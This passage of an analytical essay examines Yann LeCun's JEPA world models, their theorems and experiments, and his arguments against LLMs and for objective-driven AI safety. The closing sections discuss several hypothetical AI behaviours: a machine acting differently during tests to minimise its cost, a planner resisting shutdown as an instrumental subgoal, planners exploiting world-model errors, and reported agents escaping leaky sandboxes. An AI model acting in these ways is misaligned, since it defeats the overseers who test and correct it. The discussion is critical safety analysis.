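where *z* is now the true state, *z′* is the next one, η is Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state persists. The network sees only pictures that some unknown process generates from these states. If its embeddings satisfy the Gaussian constraint, and those of successive views are as close together as possible, then they equal the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

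The proof splits any function of a Gaussian variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between successive views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. When ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any nonlinear part makes the representation less predictable, so the best possible representation is linear.

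The guarantee fails for every other distribution in this class of worlds. It requires the most predictable feature of a variable to be a straight-line function of that variable. Klindt and colleagues show that this happens only if the slope of the log-probability is linear, which makes the log-probability a downward parabola and the distribution a bell curve. For example, if a joint's angle is spread evenly between two stops, its most predictable feature is a curve that flattens near the stops, so an encoder that learns this feature squeezes the outer angles together.

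In simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian variables, linear readouts of the embeddings explained more than 99.9 percent of the variation in the true variables. For a simulated arm with two joints, the figure was 95 percent when the joint angles followed the theorem's assumptions, but never above 50 percent on recordings of an arm pursuing goals. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data with something like a random walk. Babies instead choose where to look and what to grab, so the theorem gives little support to LeCun's analogy with them.

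*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) gives a guarantee for a related objective without assuming Gaussian variables, provided that different actions change the world in sufficiently different ways. For *d* hidden variables, 2*d* + 1 such actions are enough, or five for the two-jointed arm. This fits the developmental evidence about the value of acting.

### Standing still and moving

Klindt's theorem assumes that a single picture contains the variables of interest, but a single picture does not show velocity. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a sharp still of a pendulum looks the same whether it is swinging left or right, so no encoder can recover the direction from it. LeWorldModel trains its predictor to match the embedding of one still frame. In the released versions for four environments, linear readouts explained about 95 percent of the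 variation in position but did no better than chance on velocity.

The readouts also failed when given three successive embeddings, as many as the predictor uses. Three frames together do show motion, so the limits of a single still don't explain this failure, and the fault may lie partly in training. The standard version of Push-T damps motion so heavily that velocity hardly matters, which helps explain why LeWorldModel scored well. For a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues switched off the damping and started the simulation from identical pictures with opposite velocities. The true paths moved more than 230 pixels apart in six seconds, while the predicted paths separated by less than one percent of that distance.

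This is the blurry-video problem with embeddings instead of pixels, and it arises because LeWorldModel lacks the latent variable that LeCun's 2022 design used to choose between futures. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a motion code computed from the differences between frames. In a task that required stopping at a goal, their method brought a pendulum 55 percent closer to the goal, and a cart with a pole 64 percent closer, than a baseline with the same memory. The method still predicts representations, so the finding counts against LeWorldModel's training target but not against JEPA in general. Tech Times reported that other work from LeCun's circle, in late May 2026, had already found current models brittle.

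Generative models are a more serious threat to the argument for JEPA. On slides from April, LeCun (2026) wrote that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. Five months later, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presented a generative model, pretrained on text, images, video and 3D, that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. It also outperforms specialised systems at reconstructing real places from photographs. Atlas uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Different noise leads to different pictures, so the model can produce one sharp, plausible future instead of the average of all of them.

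LeCun's objection about blur does not apply to such a model, and the claim on his slide is too sweeping, but his argument about wasted effort still holds. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's generative video model, after adapting it to robot data. Cosmos took four minutes per action to evaluate 80 candidates at a time and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action to evaluate 800 at a time. One comparison with a 2025 model cannot settle the matter, and World Labs' announcement contains no comparable robot trial, but the difference in speed is large for a robot that has to act quickly.

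### Schmidhuber's 1992 loss

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep-learning pioneer at the Swiss institute IDSIA, argues that JEPA's central idea is thirty years older than LeCun's paper. In his March 2026 note *Who invented JEPA?*, which DeSegur quotes, he calls JEPA "essentially identical" to a system he published with Daniel Prelinger.

In Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, the opening example is a sentence that begins "Henrietta eats". A listener can't know the next word but can expect a kind of food. So one network classifies the next word, and a second network, which sees only the first two words, predicts the classification instead of the word. The classifying network minimises

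α*M* + (1 − α)*D*

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The match term *M* is the squared distance between prediction and classification, summed over the examples. The discrimination term *D* falls as different inputs receive more distinct classifications, which prevents the networks from calling everything by the same name.

*M* corresponds to the first term of LeWorldModel's loss, and *D* serves the same purpose as SIGReg. Both methods aim to predict only what is predictable. LeCun added the latent variable, the actions and the planning. Schmidhuber and Prelinger tested their method on two-symbol sentences and short strings of bits, using networks with at most a dozen hidden units each. They related their approach to an earlier method, IMAX, in which Becker and Hinton trained two networks to produce outputs that carry information about each other.

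LeCun replied in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* in 2022 that "flag-planting" is easy. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces a post in which he jokes that he wrote f(x) = 0 at school and, since every theory is a special case of it, "invented everything". He replied more seriously on LinkedIn in April 2026, writing that neither man had invented world models and that ideas are easy to come by: "Showing how to make them work is what really matters."

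The joke doesn't apply, because the 1992 loss is a specific recipe rather than a formula that covers everything. DeSegur found no citation of it in LeCun's 2022 paper or the main JEPA papers that followed, and it deserved one. LeCun's serious reply is a fair claim to credit for systems like V-JEPA 2, which nobody could have built in 1992. It also commits him to a standard that his larger design, with its hierarchy and configurator, has not yet met.

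### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue the design at his own company. In his departure post, he promised systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Four months later the company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The company had twelve employees at the time, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial applications might take years.

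LeCun considers open research essential, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes publishing as part of AMI's strategy. But the papers on LeWorldModel and the Gaussian theorem list him under New York University and list no author under AMI. The health-technology company Nabla is to get first access to AMI's models, and AMI has also explored manufacturing and biomedicine. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported that even the partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what those companies are building.

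## What LeCun concludes about language models and safety

LeCun is basing his company on world models because he thinks LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. His main arguments are that their mistakes accumulate as they write and that text contains too little information about the world. He also argues that machines built to his design would be safer, because engineers could write rules of conduct into the objective functions the machines minimise.

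### One token after another

An LLM is autoregressive: it produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next token from the result. Any mistake therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun said that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is *e* and nothing ever brings the answer back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

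P(right) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.001, this gives 90 percent for 100 tokens, 37 percent for 1,000 and 0.005 percent for 10,000.

The formula has three premises: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and no error can be undone. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". But the third premise matters most. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a 5 percent chance, at each token, of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track at any given moment then settles at

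0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98 percent

and stays there however long the answer gets. The model still goes wrong about ten times in 10,000 tokens, for about 20 tokens each time. That does little harm if it is drafting a proof and crosses out the false steps. It could do a lot of harm if one of the mistakes deletes a customer's database.

Some evidence fits LeCun's curve. The evaluation group METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of task described METR's early data well. At that constant risk, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of tasks lasting about 19 minutes. People's success rates fell more slowly, perhaps because people are better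 at correcting their own mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them look up words and keep a running total of the numbers, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. The models made more mistakes per step as the task went on, which is worse than if their errors were independent. This happened partly because their earlier mistakes were still in the text they were reading. Larger models had the same problem. Models trained to reason before answering mostly did not, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

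The half-life has also grown quickly. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model completed half of all tasks that take a person about an hour. By February 2026, its estimate for the best model exceeded ten hours, with a wide margin of error. Later that year, the leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If an agent writes a million tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time, it makes about 0.7 unrecovered errors per million tokens, about 1,400 times fewer than in the example above. LeCun's arithmetic is correct for unrecovered errors, but it sets no lower limit on *e*, so we can't use it to calculate the length at which LLMs must fail.

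LeCun's reply to such counterexamples, which he gave to Manyika, is that some systems "which are no longer pure LLMs" reason by search. The LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. This describes some systems fairly, but many reasoning models write a single long chain of tokens in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. They learned to do this through RL after pretraining, but they still produce one token at a time, which is the process the compounding-error argument was about. For these models, LeCun's remark narrows the claim instead of defending it. If a "pure" LLM is one that never checks its work, the argument no longer applies to the models that people use for hard problems.

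LeCun also objected in 2024 that an LLM uses the same amount of computation on every token, so it cannot devote more to a harder question. But by his own account, the total is proportional to the number of tokens, and a reasoning model can write a hundred tokens for an easy question and a hundred thousand for a hard one. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. The ability did appear, but he was mostly wrong about the blueprint. He still holds that systems should search among abstract representations instead of strings of tokens. That might be more efficient, but AI has done a great deal of mathematics without searching that way.

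LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development when he says that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He said this at an event in Seoul in October 2026, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The exception is large, because AI models that year solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is also hard to reconcile with the compounding-error argument, whose formula doesn't depend on subject matter. By that argument, LLMs should do worst on long proofs, which one false step can ruin. The exception makes more sense if what matters is whether a model can detect its errors, as it can when a program checks its proof or runs its code.

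Errors also accumulate in LeCun's own design, because a world model that predicts many steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next. The design needs the same remedy, so his robot replans after every movement, which amounts to a high recovery rate.

### An object on a table

The argument about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, applies to answers of any length. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object sitting on a table. Everyone knows that pushing the table moves the object too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

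When users put the question to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and later to GPT-4, they got the answer that the object would move with the table. GPT-3.5's training text came mostly from before the interview, so the answer is very unlikely to have been copied from LeCun. Either some text does explain such things or, more probably, a model can learn them from millions of sentences that take them for granted.

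LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the general claim later in 2022: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022) quotes the line. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, agreed with it but complained that he had published much the same view in 2020. Fridman put the opposite case to LeCun in 2024, saying that a model could piece together gravity by reading a trillion jokes about people knocking over cups. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn about the world is "just not present in text". He does not insist that a system must have a body, however, and said that a simulated environment could provide the grounding.

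LeCun's general claim is now hard to test on the leading models, because most of them train on images as well as text. He dismissed early visual extensions of LLMs as "hacks" that gave the models no real understanding of physics. Small experiments are a cleaner way to test whether a network that predicts sequences also learns about the world that produced those sequences.

The best-known early result was encouraging. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They gave the network neither the rules nor any picture of the board, but they could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello is an easy case,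 though, because the list of moves determines the board completely, while a story about a kitchen leaves out nearly everything the kitchen contains.

Later experiments showed that good predictions can come from a bad model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained nonexistent streets and flyovers across other roads. When the researchers closed one percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 percent. Networks trained on random routes recovered a better map than those trained on efficient ones, which fits Klindt and colleagues' advice on collecting data.

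In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. When they fine-tuned it to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied an incorrect law of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

LeCun's supporters could cite both results against LLMs, but the planetary result also counts against LeCun. The network learned to forecast well from observations of moving bodies, with no labels or rewards, but it did not find Newton's law. This directly challenges the fourth premise of the 2021 essay, that prediction builds up background knowledge. LeCun told Manyika that planetary motion becomes simple once you choose the right representation. Predicting raw positions evidently does not guarantee that a network will find that representation. A JEPA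 might do better, since it learns a representation that makes prediction easier, but the experiment did not include one.

### A JEPA that reads

LeCun's group has since compared the two kinds of training on text. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, started from the conjecture that models trained separately on images and on text represent the world more similarly as they grow. To measure the similarity, they took 1,024 captioned pictures and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a text model. They then calculated the share of neighbours that matched, which would be about .01 by chance.

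| Text model | Parameters | What training paired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | Two texts about the same picture | .184 |
| Next-token model | 109 million | A text and its continuation | .111 |
| JEPA | 109 million | Two masked copies of the same text | .088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | A text and its continuation | .154 |

The small JEPA beat an LLM 660 times its size that was trained on over 100 times as much text. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, Cadot (2026) quotes an AI influencer who concluded that LeCun was right.

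He was only partly right. The winning JEPA was trained without images, so its success cannot show that a machine needs vision. The JEPA trained on masked copies of single texts came last, so predicting representations was not enough. The decisive factor was training on pairs of texts about the same thing. Two descriptions of a dog on a beach share a subject but differ in wording, so a network that has to give them similar embeddings learns to ignore the wording. A text and its continuation share an author and a style as well as a subject, so next-token training does less to make a network separate the subject from the author and style.

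The architecture did have some effect. In a smaller experiment on photographs with five human captions each, next-token training on pairs of captions raised the score only from .042 to .043, while a JEPA using pairs of captions reached .062.

The paper's theorem considers two encoders, one trained only on photographs and the other only on captions, with the same scenes paired for both. The encoders then have exactly the same loss when it is written in terms of scenes. If the best solution is unique up to a rotation, they must learn the same embedding up to a rotation. The proof assumes that every caption fully determines its scene, which no real caption does.

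Training the JEPA also requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. For the large model, each picture came with its original web caption and two more generated from the picture by an image-captioning network, so visual information reached the JEPA indirectly. In a smaller run, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the generated captions with a paraphrase of the web caption, and the score dropped from .107 to .060. The headline score also excludes a run with a different setting that reached only .121, although the average of all four runs, .168, still beats the LLM.

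The score measures whether two models group things in similar ways. It doesn't measure reasoning or knowledge of physics, and the JEPA cannot write a sentence without a separate decoder. The LLM's score is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view of text. It is 15 times the score expected by chance, so ordinary text must contain a fair amount of information about how things look.

### Guardrails as costs

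LeCun's case for his own design includes a claim about safety. He calls the approach objective-driven AI. Developers train an LLM to behave well and have to hope that the training carries over to new prompts. In an objective-driven machine, guardrails would be among the costs it minimises each time it plans. His examples in 2024 were to obey humans, and not to obey them if that would hurt other people. If *ŝ*(*a*) is the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan *a*, the machine chooses the plan that minimises

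C(*ŝ*(*a*)) + Σᵢ λᵢ Gᵢ(*ŝ*(*a*))

where C is the cost of failing at the task, each Gᵢ is the cost of breaking a guardrail, and λᵢ sets how much that guardrail counts. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises LeCun's view as the claim that such systems will be safe by construction.

The design guarantees only that the chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost of those the machine evaluated. For the plan to be safe, the costs must measure what people care about, the world model must predict the outcome correctly, and the critic's estimates of later costs must stay accurate in situations unlike those it was trained on.

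The cost functions are the hardest part. LeCun said in 2022 that it is "very simple to hardwire" drives such as a baby's urge to stand up. That is plausible for standing, because a sensor can measure the height of the head, but no sensor measures obedience or harm. Engineers could train a network on human judgements of harm, but they would then have to hope that the training carries over to new cases, which is LeCun's objection to LLMs. Choosing the weights is also a problem. If λ is too small, a large enough gain on the task outweighs the guardrail. If it is enormous, a household robot may never move, because almost any movement carries some risk of hurting someone.

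Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's paper proposes building in drives that make machines want to help people, but nobody knows how to write such a drive as a cost function. The critic, the module that learns to predict future costs, is a further risk because its estimates can diverge from the built-in cost in new situations. Byrnes's objection is strong, and a better world model would not answer it, because better predictions would only make a machine more competent at minimising the wrong cost.

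An imperfect world model creates its own danger, because a planner searches for plans that score well, including those that do so only because the model is wrong. Suppose a robot considers 800 dangerous shortcuts and its world model fails to predict the danger in one case out of 1,000. The chance that at least one shortcut looks safe is 1 − 0.999^800, or 55 percent, and the robot will prefer that one because it is quick. This calculation applies LeCun's compounding-error formula to plans instead of tokens, and it has the same weakness of assuming that errors are independent. Engineers could reduce the risk by making the robot avoid plans whose outcomes it predicts with little confidence.

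LeCun describes the work more modestly than "safe by construction" suggests. He told Fridman that there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety, and that engineers would correct the guardrails whenever a machine did something unexpected. He compared this with turbojets, which became reliable through decades of refinement without a general theory of jet safety. The comparison works as long as early failures show up in testing and are small enough to learn from. Unlike a turbine blade, a machine that predicts what people will do could behave differently during a test if doing so helped minimize its cost function.

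### "Zero concerns"

LeCun thinks the failures will be small because progress will be gradual. He expects machines as smart as a cat before machines as smart as a person, and he expects many groups to build them and improve the guardrails along the way. He told Fridman that if one machine goes rogue, other people's well-behaved machines can stop it. He sees a much bigger danger in a few companies controlling everyone's information through proprietary AI.

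He also rejects the idea that intelligent machines would want power. He says the desire to dominate is hardwired in social species such as chimpanzees and baboons, but orangutans lack it despite being nearly as smart as people, so machines will lack it unless someone builds it in. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone produces ambition, but it doesn't address the argument of his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's view that an AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm. For example, a robot told to fetch tea will fail if someone switches it off, so a planner built to avoid failure has a reason to prevent that, even without a drive to dominate. Hinton's argument applies especially to objective-driven AI, which LeCun wants to be good at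 planning and at breaking tasks into subgoals. LeCun can answer that a guardrail would penalise resisting people, but safety would then depend on setting that penalty correctly.

LeCun has not softened his public statements. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were harming teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he considered Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that in the same interview he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. A leak explains how an agent got out but not why it used the opening, and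 an objective-driven agent with a badly written cost function could use it too.

In Seoul eleven days later, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that developers can fine-tune LLMs to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper standards, AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft. The remark about fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman in 2024, that LLMs "are not controllable" and that fine-tuning can never cover the enormous range of possible prompts.

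The remark about current AI also leaves out the systems LeCun is trying to build. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. In 2024 he said this would take at least a decade and probably much longer, while Digital Watch reports that he hopes for human-level AI within five to ten years, probably with a new architecture. He told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a brilliant doctoral student. Professors who manage students cleverer than themselves have the help of a university, a legal system and a student who shares most of their values. In LeCun's design, the cost functions would have to supply those values.
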